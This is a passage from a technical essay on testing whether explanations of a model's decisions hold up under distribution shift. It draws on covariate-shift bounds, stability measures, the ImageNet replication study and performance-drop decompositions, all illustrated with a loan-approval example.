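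All this assumes that the tester knows *d*, which requires knowing both the true rule and the surrogate. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) gives a way to look for possible surrogates without knowing either.

One test starts with a classifier trained on the original data. It then trains other classifiers to give the same answers as the first on that data and different answers on the new items. Agreeing on one more original item counts for more than disagreeing on every new item. As a baseline, the test also trains classifiers to disagree with the first on unseen items from the original source. If the disagreement is greater on the new items than on these unseen ones, the original data didn't determine the answers on the new items, and the first classifier may fail on them.

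Ginsberg and colleagues want to warn people who deploy classifiers about shifts on which rival rules can disagree. Someone testing explanations should look for these shifts, because other shifts cannot expose a surrogate rule.

The result depends on which rivals the tester allows. The rule "Reject anyone called Ingrid" fits every teaching applicant in the lending example but differs from explanation A on the new names. Ginsberg and colleagues limit the rivals to the same kind of model as the original, trained in the same way. For human recipients, the natural limit is the rules a person could plausibly infer from the teaching items and explanations.

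### A limit on how far error can rise

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that also depends on a set of allowed rules. For any rule *h* in that set:

probe error of *h* ≤ teaching error of *h* + ½*D* + *λ*

The teaching error is the share of items from the teaching process that the rule gets wrong. *D* measures the difference between the two processes:

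*D* = 2 × the largest gap, over all pairs of allowed rules, between the share of teaching items on which the two rules disagree and the share of probe items on which they disagree

Finally, *λ* is the lowest combined error of any single allowed rule, meaning its teaching error plus its probe error.

The distance is based on disagreements between rules because an error is itself a disagreement, between the rule someone follows and the true one. If a shift doesn't change how often any two allowed rules disagree, it can't change their error rates much. Ben-David and colleagues also prove a version that uses total variation, but it is looser because total variation counts changes that no allowed rule responds to.

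The proof compares *h* with *h*\*, the rule with the lowest combined error on the teaching and probe items. On the probe items, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½*D* higher on the probe items than on the teaching items. On the teaching items, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The probe error of *h* is therefore at most its teaching error plus ½*D* plus *λ*, the sum of *h*\*'s errors on the two sets of items.

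Suppose the allowed rules in the lending example use only debt and length of employment. Changing names and towns then gives *D* = 0, whereas the proxy A-distance was at its maximum of 2. When 30 of 100 applicants become recent hires, explanations A and B disagree on none of the teaching items and 30% of the probe items. No pair of allowed rules has a larger gap between these two rates, because only 30% of the applicants changed, so ½*D* is 0.30. B is right everywhere, so *λ* is zero. The bound on A's probe error is therefore 30%, which equals the share of probe items its readers get wrong.

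But B has the same bound, and its probe error is zero. An upper bound can show that a shift is too small, since with *λ* = 0 no rule can lose ten points unless *D* is at least 0.2. But a large *D* doesn't show that the shift is large enough, because a surrogate rule may still get every probe item right.

The bound can also be very loose. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) gives an example with cutoff rules on a line. Teaching items are spread evenly from 0 to 2, probe items from 0 to 1, and the true cutoff is at ½. A rule that gets 1% of the teaching items wrong gets 2% of the probe items wrong. But a variant of *D* in which one rule of each pair is always the true one is 0.25, which suggests that the error could rise by 25 points. The largest gap comes from cutoffs that are badly wrong on the teaching items, which nobody who had studied those items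 would use.

The bound is even weaker with samples of ordinary size, because estimating *D* from *m* items per set adds a term that shrinks slowly as *m* grows. With 100 items per set and 95% confidence, the term is about 2.0 for rules that have one cutoff for debt and one for employment, even though an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take roughly 370,000 items per set.

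The remaining term, *λ*, matters because two sets can look identical and still need opposite rules. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) constructs such a case. The teaching items are numbers from −1 to 0, and the right answer is "yes" above −½. The probe items are numbers from 1 to 2, and the right answer is "yes" below 1½. The rule "yes between −½ and 1½" is right on every item, so *λ* is zero.

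Adding 1 to every teaching item and subtracting 1 from every probe item makes both sets fill the range from 0 to 1 and reduces any distance between them to zero. But the right answers are now opposite at every point, so each rule's two error rates add up to 1, and *λ* rises from 0 to 1.

An embedding that loses the length of employment can put two low-debt loan applicants, one with a long career and one just hired, in the same place even though the right answers for them differ. Calculating *λ* requires the right answers to the probe items, so comparing the items alone cannot rule this problem out.

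### The smallest shift that breaks an explanation

A tester can also begin with an error rate that would be unacceptable and look for the smallest shift that produces it. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call the size of that shift the stability of a system. Let *p* be the distribution of the items already tested, *R* the error on an item (1 if wrong, 0 if right) and *y* the unacceptable error rate. Then:

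stability = the smallest KL(*q* ‖ *p*) among all distributions *q* with an average error of at least *y*

Searching through every possible *q* would be hopeless, but an equivalent formula, called the dual, has only one unknown:

stability = the maximum over *t* of [*ty* − ln(average of e<sup>*tR*</sup> under *p*)]

The best value of *t* also gives the worst shift, which multiplies each item's weight by e<sup>*tR*</sup> and then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

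Say that recipients get 10% of the items wrong and the tester wants to know what it would take to reach 30%. The maximum is at *t* = 1.35, where e<sup>*t*</sup> is 3.86. After rescaling, every wrongly answered item counts 3 times as much as before and every correctly answered one 0.78 times as much. The cost is:

0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) = 0.154 nats

No reweighting smaller than 0.154 nats can raise the error to 30%, and many of that size or larger don't either. Removing every item that recipients got wrong is a reweighting of 0.105 nats, and it lowers the error to zero. Like the Ben-David bound, stability can show that a shift is too small, but not that it is large enough.

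The estimate is also rough when the sample is small. If recipients get 10 of 100 items wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from 5.5% to 17.4%, and the stability from 0.30 down to 0.05 nats.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, put a similar quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. They find the nearest distribution, measured by KL divergence, at which a finding such as a positive average effect disappears. The s-value is e<sup>−KL</sup>, so a value near 1 means that a tiny shift can remove the finding, and a value near 0 means that the finding is stable. For an average of some quantity *Z*, the s-value is the minimum over *t* of the average of e<sup>*tZ*</sup> under the original distribution.

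This can be applied directly to the explanation gain. Among the 100 lending applicants, explanation A turned a wrong answer into a right one for 14 and a right answer into a wrong one for 4, and it made no difference for 82. (This treats each group as giving one answer per applicant.) The s-value of its ten-point gain is:

0.82 + 2 × √(0.14 × 0.04) = 0.97

A reweighting of only 0.03 nats would eliminate the gain. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning, but say any cutoff should depend on how much shift to expect.

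### Which items the shift may reweight

When every answer is either right or wrong, the 0.154 nats depend only on the two error rates, 10% and 30%. The figure is the same whether the errors are careless slips spread over all kinds of applicants or come from a surrogate rule that fails on recent hires.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler's directional version distinguishes these cases. Only the distribution of one chosen variable changes, and the distribution of everything else given that variable stays the same. Suppose recent hires make up 10% of the items, and recipients get all of those wrong and everything else right. Tripling the share of recent hires, a shift of 0.154 nats, raises the error rate to 30%. If the error rate is instead 10% at every length of employment, no change in the distribution of employment length can raise it.

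With employment treated as two groups, its directional s-value for A's ten-point gain is 0.83. The gain disappears when recent hires rise from 30% to 60% of applicants. This result is more useful to a tester than the general figure because a bank might actually see such a shift.

### Failures that reweighting cannot reach

All of these measures need some failures in the data. Suppose a tester has tried explanation A only on new applicants with long careers, for whom A's readers make no mistakes. Reweighting correct answers cannot produce a wrong one, so A's stability is infinite, the best possible score. But A's readers would approve every low-debt recent hire whom the model rejects.

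This restriction arises because the KL divergence is infinite for any population with recent hires, so the search excludes all such populations. Namkoong and colleagues acknowledge this limit, as do Gupta and Rothenhäusler. It matters more for explanations than for most of their examples because a surrogate rule, by definition, agrees with the true rule on the teaching items.

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, allow the items themselves to change. They set one penalty, *θ*<sub>1</sub>, for moving items and another, *θ*<sub>2</sub>, for changing their weights. Their measure is the smallest total penalty needed to raise the error to a chosen level *r*. If *θ*<sub>1</sub> is infinite, the items cannot move, and the measure reduces to the earlier ones.

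For right-or-wrong answers, it needs only the distance *d*\* from each item to the nearest one that would count as an error. With the KL price for weights, the dual is:

maximum over *h* of [*hr* − *θ*<sub>2</sub> ln(average of e<sup>max(*h* − *θ*<sub>1</sub>*d*\*, 0)/*θ*<sub>2</sub></sup>)]

In principle, this gives explanation A a finite score. If every low-debt applicant has been employed for exactly five years, moving 30% of all applicants to just under one year produces a 30% error rate. The method squares distances, so with employment measured in years and no reweighting, the size of this shift is 0.3 × 4², or 4.8, times *θ*<sub>1</sub>. In months, it is about 691 times *θ*<sub>1</sub>. The choice of units therefore partly determines whether a change in employment looks larger than a change in debt.

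A more serious obstacle is that the method of Blanchet and colleagues keeps an item's right answer fixed when the item is moved. That makes sense for typing errors and noisy sensors, but it is wrong for recent hires. An approved applicant moved from five years on the job to eight months would still count as approved, so A's readers would gain a point and B's readers would lose one. To use the method on explanations, a tester would have to query the lending model again about every changed applicant. For A's readers, *d*\* would then be the distance to the disagreement region.

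### Why no threshold on distance can work

The names-and-towns example is evidence against a fixed minimum distance above which any shift counts as a fair test. But one could blame the example's irrelevant features and ask for a better measure of distance. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, construct examples that have no irrelevant features.

In one of them, every item is a point on a circle, and every allowed rule is a straight line through the center, with one answer on each side. The teaching items fill the lower right quarter of the circle. One probe set fills the upper right quarter, next to the teaching items, and another fills the upper left quarter, opposite them.

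A line through the center puts opposite points on opposite sides. Two rules that agree on all the teaching items must therefore agree on the whole opposite quarter, so no surrogate rule can fail there. In the neighboring quarter, two rules can agree on every teaching item and still disagree on every probe item. In the hardest case, even the best learner has an expected error of 25% in the neighboring quarter, compared with zero in the opposite quarter.

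The nearer set is excellent for exposing a surrogate, while the farther set is useless despite having the larger Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far the points would have to travel to turn one set into another). Any minimum Wasserstein distance low enough to allow the nearer set therefore also allows the farther one. The KL divergence doesn't help, because it is infinite for both.

*D* ranks these two sets correctly, but it fails on Dong and colleagues' next example. The points again lie on a circle, and every allowed rule is a line within 45 degrees of vertical. These lines all cross the top and bottom arcs and miss the arcs at the sides. If the teaching items lie at the sides, all the rules fit them equally well, and probe items at the top and bottom can expose a wrong one. Teaching items at the top and bottom already single out the right rule, leaving no wrong rule for probe items at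 the sides to expose.

Swapping the sets changes the best learner's expected error from 25% to zero, but it doesn't change the Wasserstein distance or *D*, and the KL divergence is infinite in both directions. Hanneke and Kpotufe make the same point about every symmetric distance, meaning one that doesn't depend on the order of the sets.

The lending example also shows that a distance computed from the items alone cannot determine whether a shift will expose an error in an explanation. If the lending model had no employment condition, Explanation A would be correct, and the recent hires would expose no error in it. The applicants would still be the same, and so would every distance between the two sets.

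Dong and colleagues instead propose weighting the rules that still fit the teaching items by how likely each one is, then calculating how uncertain the answer to each probe item remains. In both circle examples, this uncertainty averages 0.5 nats for the useful probe set and zero for the useless one.

If a tester considers A and B equally likely after seeing the teaching items, each low-debt recent hire contributes ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and every other applicant contributes nothing. The set with 30% recent hires scores 0.21, and the set with new names and towns scores zero. But the tester has to list the candidate rules in advance. If the list contains only A and B, a set of applicants with foreign debts can also score zero, because neither rule uses an exchange rate.

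## Telling harder items from shifted items

A probe set can reach the disagreement region and also be harder in ordinary ways, such as having longer sums or vaguer wording. Accuracy then falls for two reasons, and the tester has to work out how much of the fall is due to the explanation. Researchers testing image classifiers had the same problem in 2019, when they built a copy of a famous test set and every model did worse on it.

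### The re-created ImageNet test

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. By 2019, researchers had been tuning classifiers against the same test photographs for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether the scores would hold up on new photographs. They took photographs from Flickr, the original source, and copied the original sorting procedure. Paid workers saw a grid of 48 candidates for a class and picked the ones that belonged to it. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. The researchers then drew 10,000 photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test set.

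Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points. The best model went from 83% to 72%. With 10,000 photographs the margin of error is about one point, so chance could not explain the drop. Too much tuning didn't fit the pattern either, because it should have hurt the newest models most, and the better models actually lost slightly less. That left some difference between the photographs themselves. To see how much the selection mattered, Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidates:

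| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | – |
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Only photographs with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three new sets used the same source, classes and sorting procedure, and the researchers removed wrongly labeled photographs from each. The choice of photographs alone changed the result by about 14 points.

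Were the matched photographs simply harder? Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, put the question to people. Five of the researchers trained themselves on the 1,000 classes and then labeled 1,000 photographs from each test set, shuffled together. Any valid label counted as correct. No one's accuracy differed by more than a point between the sets, while the models lost 5 to 8 points. (Three of the five had seen the photographs during an earlier round of labeling, but the two who hadn't got the same result.)

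The people did find some of the new photographs harder, in that they took longer over them. Their median time was a minute or less for 756 of the original photographs and 714 of the new ones. On these quick photographs, the strongest model lost 3.9 points, compared with 5.9 on all the photographs. Difficulty for people therefore explains part of the models' drop, but not most of it. An item can also be harder for one kind of recipient and not for another, so the control group in an explanation test must have the same kind of recipients as the group that reads the explanations.

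Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching was biased. Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so one with a measured frequency of 0.8 might have a true frequency of 0.7 or 0.9. ImageNet's photographs had already been filtered for quality, and most had high true frequencies, so a measurement of 0.8 was more likely to be too low. Among the unfiltered candidates from Flickr, the same measurement was more likely to be too high. Matching on the measurements therefore replaced clear photographs with less clear ones.

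The researchers had 40 new workers judge each photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the copy, although in the first measurements the copy's average had been slightly higher. Reweighting the copy's photographs to match the original set's frequencies cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Judgments from 40 workers still contain some noise, and correcting for it reduced the drop to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

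More recent work attributes part of the drop to scoring as well. A photograph of a desk may also show a laptop and a mouse, but the standard score accepts only one label. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) found more than one valid label for 48% of images in the re-created set and 16% in the original. When they accepted any valid label, the range of drops across 315 models fell from 6–14 points to 0–11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point.

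I am wary of taking the 48% and 16% at face value, because different projects relabeled the two sets, and more generous labeling by one project would produce the same contrast.

Shankar and colleagues applied one procedure to both sets and still found drops of 5 to 8 points when any valid label counted as correct. The selection and scoring explanations also overlap, because a crowded photograph is likely to have both several valid labels and a lower selection frequency. Their effects therefore can't simply be added. Together they probably explain most of the original drop, but nobody has accounted for the remaining few points.

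Choosing items because a system fails on them makes this problem worse. According to the full title of *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), such "failure screens" enrich image benchmarks for label errors. The same worry applies to a later experiment with human recipients, because its designers chose the split that maximized the AI's drop in performance.

### Splitting a drop into three parts

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a general method for dividing a performance drop by cause. Like the three steps described earlier for TabPFN v2, the method compares the teaching and probe processes only on the kinds of items that both produce, and counts everything else separately.

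Let *p* be the distribution of teaching items, *q* that of probe items, and *s* a shared distribution made up of items common in both. Write *e*<sub>teach</sub>(*x*) for the error rate on item *x* when the teaching process supplies the right answer, and *e*<sub>probe</sub>(*x*) for the error rate when the probe process does. The drop in accuracy is the sum of three terms:

1. (average of *e*<sub>teach</sub> over *s*) − (average of *e*<sub>teach</sub> over *p*)
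2. average over *s* of (*e*<sub>probe</sub> − *e*<sub>teach</sub>)
3. (average of *e*<sub>probe</sub> over *q*) − (average of *e*<sub>probe</sub> over *s*)

The first term is large when the probe set has more of the familiar items that recipients already found hard, such as applicants whose debts are 39% or 41% of income. The second is large when the right answers to the same items have changed, for example because the bank lowered its debt limit. The third is large when recipients do poorly on items that were rare or absent in teaching, such as recent hires.

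The shared distribution gives most weight to items that are common on both sides:

*s*(*x*) is proportional to *p*(*x*)*q*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*))

The tester can set the weights without calculating *p* or *q*. As with the proxy A-distance, the tester trains a classifier to guess which set an item came from, but uses its predicted probability instead of its final answer. If the sets are equally large, each teaching item is weighted by the probability that it is a probe item, and each probe item by the probability that it is a teaching item. Items that the classifier confidently places in the correct set therefore get little weight.

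Suppose that readers of explanation A, which mentions only debt, add up borderline debts wrongly a quarter of the time. The teaching process produces no recent hires, and the probe process produces some:

| Applicants | Share of *p* | Share of *q* | Probability of "probe" | Share of *s* | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear debts, long career | 80% | 40% | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0% |
| Borderline debts, long career | 20% | 40% | 2/3 | 1/3 | 25% |
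| Low debts, recent hire | 0% | 20% | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Accuracy falls 25 points, from 95% to 70%. The first term accounts for 3.3 points, the second is zero because the lending model hasn't changed, and the third accounts for 21.7. Recent hires cause 20 points of the third term. The other 1.7 come from borderline debts, which are more common in the probe set than in the shared distribution. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the first and third terms can be somewhat arbitrary in this way.

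Their example is a model that predicts from census data whether someone has a job. They trained it in West Virginia, where it was right 70% of the time, and tested it in Maryland, where it was right 61% of the time. The first term accounted for 0.8 points of the drop, changed answers for 6.3 and unfamiliar people for 1.4, with standard errors of about one point or less. The researchers knew the cause because they had deliberately left education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so people who looked identical to the model had different chances of being employed in the two states. A new model that included education was right 70% of the time in Maryland.

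When they instead trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on everyone, the third term accounted for 17.2 points of the drop and the other two for almost none. One would expect this pattern from a surrogate rule.

The split depends on how the tester describes the items. Cai and colleagues also compared two networks that classify satellite images, describing the images by each network's internal features. Both networks lost about seven points on more recent images. For an ordinary network, almost all of the loss was in the first and third terms. For the other, which was trained to represent old and new images alike, changed answers accounted for 5.3 of the 7.0 points lost.

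### When the two sets barely overlap

If every teaching applicant has a long career and every probe applicant is a recent hire, a good classifier separates the two groups perfectly, so all the weights are zero and there is no shared distribution. Cai and colleagues say their decomposition isn't valid in this case. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) explains why. Data from one process don't determine what its answers would be on items it never produces, so the change in answers on those items is undefined and nobody can estimate it from the data.

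With only a little overlap, the calculation is possible but unreliable. If only three of 100 probe applicants resemble the teaching ones, those three largely determine the probe side of the second term. In *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025), reweighting the data to correct for changed items recovered at most 15% of the drop in performance. The paper concludes that changed items alone can't explain the drop, but it also reports that the samples were probably too small for the reweighting to work, so the low recovery is weak evidence that the answers had changed.

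A tester can sometimes restore the overlap by describing items with fewer features. For example, the tester can leave out a new date stamp on the forms so that the classifier can't use it. Leaving out length of employment would also make the sets overlap, but it would move the errors on recent hires from the third term to the second.

If the model is frozen and the description of its input is complete, the second term should be zero apart from noise. If it differs from zero by more than noise, either the model has changed or the description leaves out something the model uses. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) points out that a tester who lacks the right answers to the probe items can't estimate the drop without an assumption about the shift, such as that only a few features have changed.

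In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) attribute the drop to individual variables. They first divide it into broad terms for changed items and changed answers, then score each variable by how well a shift in that variable alone would account for the pattern of losses across groups of cases. The scores are Shapley values, which average a variable's added contribution over every possible set of other variables. Unlike earlier methods, this one needs neither a diagram of which variables cause which nor strong assumptions about the form of the relationships. For a lending test, it could help show whether employment or debt is behind a drop in performance.

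Even so, this kind of decomposition shows where accuracy fell but not why recipients failed there. The third term would include both recent hires, whom explanation A gets wrong, and applicants with foreign debts, whom no reader could get right. Separating the two groups requires a comparison with other recipients.

### The change with and without explanations

The no-explanation control provides a first comparison, because the tester can subtract its fall in accuracy from the fall among readers of the explanation:

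change in explanation gain = (change in accuracy with explanations) − (change in accuracy without)

Suppose accuracy with explanations falls from 90% on new items that resemble the teaching items to 72% on the probe items, while accuracy without explanations falls from 70% to 52%. Both groups lose 18 points, so the gain from explanations stays at 20 points, which suggests that the items only became harder. But the normalized gain falls from 0.67 (20/30) to 0.42 (20/48), which suggests that the explanation also became less useful.

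Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about how much a good explanation should help as items get harder. If an explanation settles one kind of case that makes up a fifth of both sets, the raw gain should stay the same. If it gives readers a two-in-three chance of fixing any mistake they would otherwise make, the normalized gain should stay the same, and readers should have scored 84% on the probe items.

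A third assumption comes from Recht and colleagues, who used it to illustrate why the scores on their two test sets were so closely related. Each item has a difficulty *τ*, each model has a skill *k*, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(*k* − *τ*). The function Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a number, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. If the difficulties in a set follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, then:

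accuracy = Φ((*k* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1))

Converting both groups' accuracies back with the inverse of Φ and subtracting removes *μ*, the average difficulty. What remains is the advantage in skill that the explanation gave its readers, divided by √(*σ*² + 1). This is the probit scale, and the example looks different again on it:

| Scale | Items like the teaching ones | Probe items | Accuracy with explanations if the value had stayed the same |
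|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation gain | 20 points | 20 points | 72% |
| Normalized gain | 0.67 | 0.42 | 84% |
| Probit difference | 0.76 | 0.53 | 79% |

Depending on the scale, readers therefore did exactly as well as expected, 12 points worse, or 7 points worse. On the probit scale, an unchanged advantage in skill would also produce the fall from 0.76 to 0.53 if the difficulties were more spread out in the probe set, with a standard deviation of 1.74 instead of 1.

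The raw gain and the normalized gain can move in opposite directions. On an easier probe set, accuracy might rise from 90% to 97% with explanations and from 70% to 85% without them. The raw gain then falls from 20 points to 12, while the normalized gain rises from 0.67 to 0.80.

The right scale depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone deciding whether explanations are worth providing needs the raw gain, because it gives the number of extra correct answers. Normalized gain measures how much of the missing knowledge an explanation supplied, provided the tester has first corrected for unanswerable items. The probit difference is better for comparing sets of different difficulty, if the simple model of skill and difficulty is roughly right. Testers should choose a scale before they see the results, because in a case like the one above, choosing afterwards would let them pick their conclusion.

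If readers of an explanation do worse than the control on a group of items, as A's readers do inside the disagreement region, the gain is negative whichever of the three scales is used.

Noise is one reason a steady gain is less conclusive than it looks. With 100 items per set and the typical variance that Wang found for language models, the 95% margin of error on a change in gain is about 12 points, so a gain that appears steady at 20 points could actually have fallen to 8.

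A more serious problem is that the control recipients may have learned the surrogate rule from the teaching items on their own, as many did in the lending example. Using their low accuracy inside the disagreement region to measure difficulty would suggest that recent hires are extremely hard to judge, even though B's readers got every one right.

This can produce figures much like those in the main example. Suppose 20% of the probe items are recent hires whom both groups get wrong, and the other items are no harder than before. Accuracy then falls from 90% to 72% with explanations and from 70% to 56% without. The gain falls only from 20 points to 16, even though a surrogate rule causes the entire drop.

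A positive control can separate the two cases. If its readers score 95% on both sets, the probe items aren't harder for someone who knows the rule. For ImageNet, the human labelers' steady accuracy similarly showed that high scores on the new photographs were possible. When no good explanation is available, the tester can teach another group with items from the probe process. If that group does well, the items were learnable, and the original control failed because of what its teaching items left out.

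### Matching items on difficulty

The scales agree if the control group scores the same on the teaching items and the probe items. Suppose it scores 70% on both, while the other group scores 90% on the teaching items and 80% on the probe items. The other group's gain over the control is then smaller on the probe items on every scale, leaving aside differences in how spread out the difficulties are. Testers can try to keep the control group's scores equal by choosing probe items that are as difficult as the teaching items.

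Educational testers have the same problem when they write a new version of an exam. They usually use item response theory, which estimates each person's skill and each item's difficulty together from many people's answers, using a formula of the same kind as Φ(*k* − *τ*). The predictions depend only on the difference between skill and difficulty, so adding 1 to every skill and every difficulty leaves them unchanged. Estimates from two separate tests therefore have no common zero point.

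Anchor items, which appear in both tests, help separate the difficulty of the items from the skill of the group. For example, one group scores 80% on items like the teaching ones, and another scores 65% on the probe items, so the probe items look harder. But the first group got 75% of the anchor items right and the second got 60%, which puts the second group 0.42 lower in skill on the probit scale. Adding that difference back to the second group's result on the probe items, and assuming a similar spread of difficulty throughout, suggests that the first group would have scored about 79% on them. This is close to its 80% on the other items, so the two sets were almost equally difficult and the second group scored lower mainly because it was less skilled.

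Difficulty estimates must come from people who have not seen the explanations under test. All readers of explanation A get low-debt recent hires wrong, so estimates based on their answers would rate those applicants as the hardest items in the pool. A tester who then matched the probe set to the easier teaching items on difficulty would remove every applicant who could reveal A's flaw.

Recipients without explanations are a better choice, but they don't solve the problem completely. If they have studied the teaching items, they may also follow the surrogate rule, and most of the recent hires will still look too hard to include. If they haven't, their answers mainly reflect their prior assumptions about lending. The safest group has learned from examples of both kinds of applicant, because its remaining mistakes are more likely to come from awkward sums or confusing wording than from a missing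 rule.

Noise in the estimates causes the same trouble as it did for ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues work out a simple version in which the candidates are somewhat harder on average than the items they have to match. After matching with *n* judgments per item, a share of the selected set still behaves like the unmatched pool:

share = (*α* + *β*) / (*n* + *α* + *β*)

Here *α* and *β* describe how the true values vary in the pool. In an explanation test with both set to 2, recipients would get 60% of the teaching items right and 50% of the candidate probe items. With five recipients per item, the share is 44%, so probe items matched at a measured accuracy of 60% have a true accuracy of 55.6%. Ten recipients raise the true accuracy to 57.1%, and 40 raise it to 59.1%. Real data showed the same tendency. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the ImageNet matching with five workers per photograph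 instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14. The remedy is to measure the difficulty of the chosen items again with fresh recipients, because the answers used to select them make the match look better than it is.

For some shifts, a tester can avoid most of this work by using pairs of items that differ only in the shifted feature. For example, Maria Lopez has been in her job for 72 months on one form and 8 months on the other, with the same debts and wording on both. The sums are equally hard, so if readers get the first form right and the second wrong, arithmetic is unlikely to be the cause. This method works only when the tester can produce the shift by editing a feature. Editing a personal loan item this way can't produce a matching business loan item, so a tester checking whether an explanation carries over from one type of loan to the other still has to measure how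 hard the new items are.

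## When the probe items cannot be answered

Even a reader who knows the lending model's whole rule can't judge an applicant who earns in pounds and owes in yen without the exchange rate. Neither matching items on difficulty nor changing the scale solves this. The normalized gain should be measured against the answerability ceiling, which is a fairer target than 100%. This ceiling is the best accuracy that any recipient could reach on the probe items with a perfect explanation of the permitted kind.

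### Four ways an item can be unanswerable

Some items have no correct answer. For example, a loan form might give the applicant's monthly income as £2,000 on one page and £4,000 on another, which puts the debts at either 60% or 30% of income. If the bank's policy doesn't cover contradictory forms, recipients asked to apply the policy can't be right or wrong. Asking them to predict the lending model's output instead mostly avoids the problem, because the model approves or rejects every form, including nonsensical ones.

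The explained model may also answer inconsistently, like the lending model that approves the same borderline file seven times in ten.

In other cases, the answer depends on facts that the explanation doesn't state and the recipient doesn't know. The applicant with debts in yen is an example. The model always applies the same exchange rate, so a reader who happened to know it would get the item right.

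Finally, the explanation may be consistent with several rules. "Approved because her debts are low and her job is steady" fits both a rule that requires six months in a job and one that requires a year. Those rules give different answers for an applicant with eight months in a job, so a reader can only guess which is right.

The last two cases overlap, since a longer explanation could have included the exchange rate. Whether it should have depends on what the tester allows.

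### When an open rule is the explainer's fault

If the test allows thirty words and the explainer knows the lending model's rule, "her job is steady" is needlessly vague. "She has held her job for at least a year" fits the limit and lets a reader answer the item about an applicant who has held her job for eight months. Because a permitted explanation could have settled that item, it counts toward the ceiling and the explainer should lose the point.

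Suppose the lending model has twenty special rules, for farmers, students, people with two mortgages and so on. Even the best thirty-word explanation would leave out most of them, so it would be unfair to subtract points for each omission. But the explainer still chose which rules to include. If it included a rule for lighthouse keepers and left out one that decides a third of all applications, a better thirty-word explanation was possible, and the ceiling should be based on that one.

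A harder case is a method that fits rules to the model's outputs on the teaching items when every teaching applicant has had the same job for five years. Those items give it no way to choose between A and B. The test probably shouldn't excuse the method for this if the tester wants to know whether the explanations work, because readers will approve the recent hires whatever the cause of the error. The method could also have produced a sentence such as "no applicant in this set had a short job history, so this rule may not apply to them." Readers of that sentence still wouldn't know the answer, but they would be much better off than A's readers because they would know that they didn't know it.

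### The hummingbird, the pea and the dollar bill

Chen and colleagues let recipients mark a question as one that the explanation doesn't settle, instead of forcing them to guess. Under their instructions, an explanation settles a question if the answer follows from the explanation and common knowledge. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" settles whether the model will say that pigs can use chopsticks, because people know that pigs are omnivores, but "Omnivores can eat meat" doesn't settle it.

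The researchers adopted this rule because annotators disagreed without it. In one example, a model explains that a monkey wouldn't outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this settled what the model would say about whether turtles can outlive sharks, since the explanation shows that the model compares lifespans. Others disagreed because the explanation doesn't mention turtles or sharks. Even with the rule, agreement between annotators was only moderate on one dataset (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and fair on the other (0.27).

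Unsettled questions were also common, even though the researchers had told the question-writing models to ask only what a reader could confidently guess. Recipients could predict an answer to only 58.7% of these on a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. On a second task, choosing the more helpful of two replies, the figure was 78.5%. For comparison, a program that makes small edits to the original question without looking at the explanation reached 55.9% on the general-knowledge set, so aiming at the explanation barely raised the share of usable questions there. (It did make the usable ones much more varied.)

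The earlier example of the hummingbird, the pea and the dollar bill comes from the instructions that Chen and colleagues gave to those models. The instructions describe the dollar bill question as a good one because the explained model had estimated that the pea weighs about 1 gram, and a dollar bill weighs about the same, so the model will probably say that the two balance. But Mayne and colleagues use the example to warn against distant probe items, because the explanation leaves out the model's own belief about a dollar bill's weight.

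Both readings make sense, but they differ in whose knowledge fills the gap. Chen and colleagues let recipients use human knowledge because checking a model's beliefs for every question would be slow and difficult. They accept that a model with an odd belief can follow its own explanation perfectly and still give a different answer from the one the recipient predicted. If the model puts the weight of a dollar bill at 5 grams, it will answer that the pea doesn't balance, and the explanation will score lower because of the model's error about the bill's weight.

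A tester who can query the model has a partial way out, which is to ask it separately what a dollar bill weighs. If it says 1 gram, the item is fair for anyone who knows that too. If it says 5 grams, no reader of the explanation could have been expected to get there. (The model might not use the same figure in both places, so this check isn't airtight.)

### The river-crossing dispute

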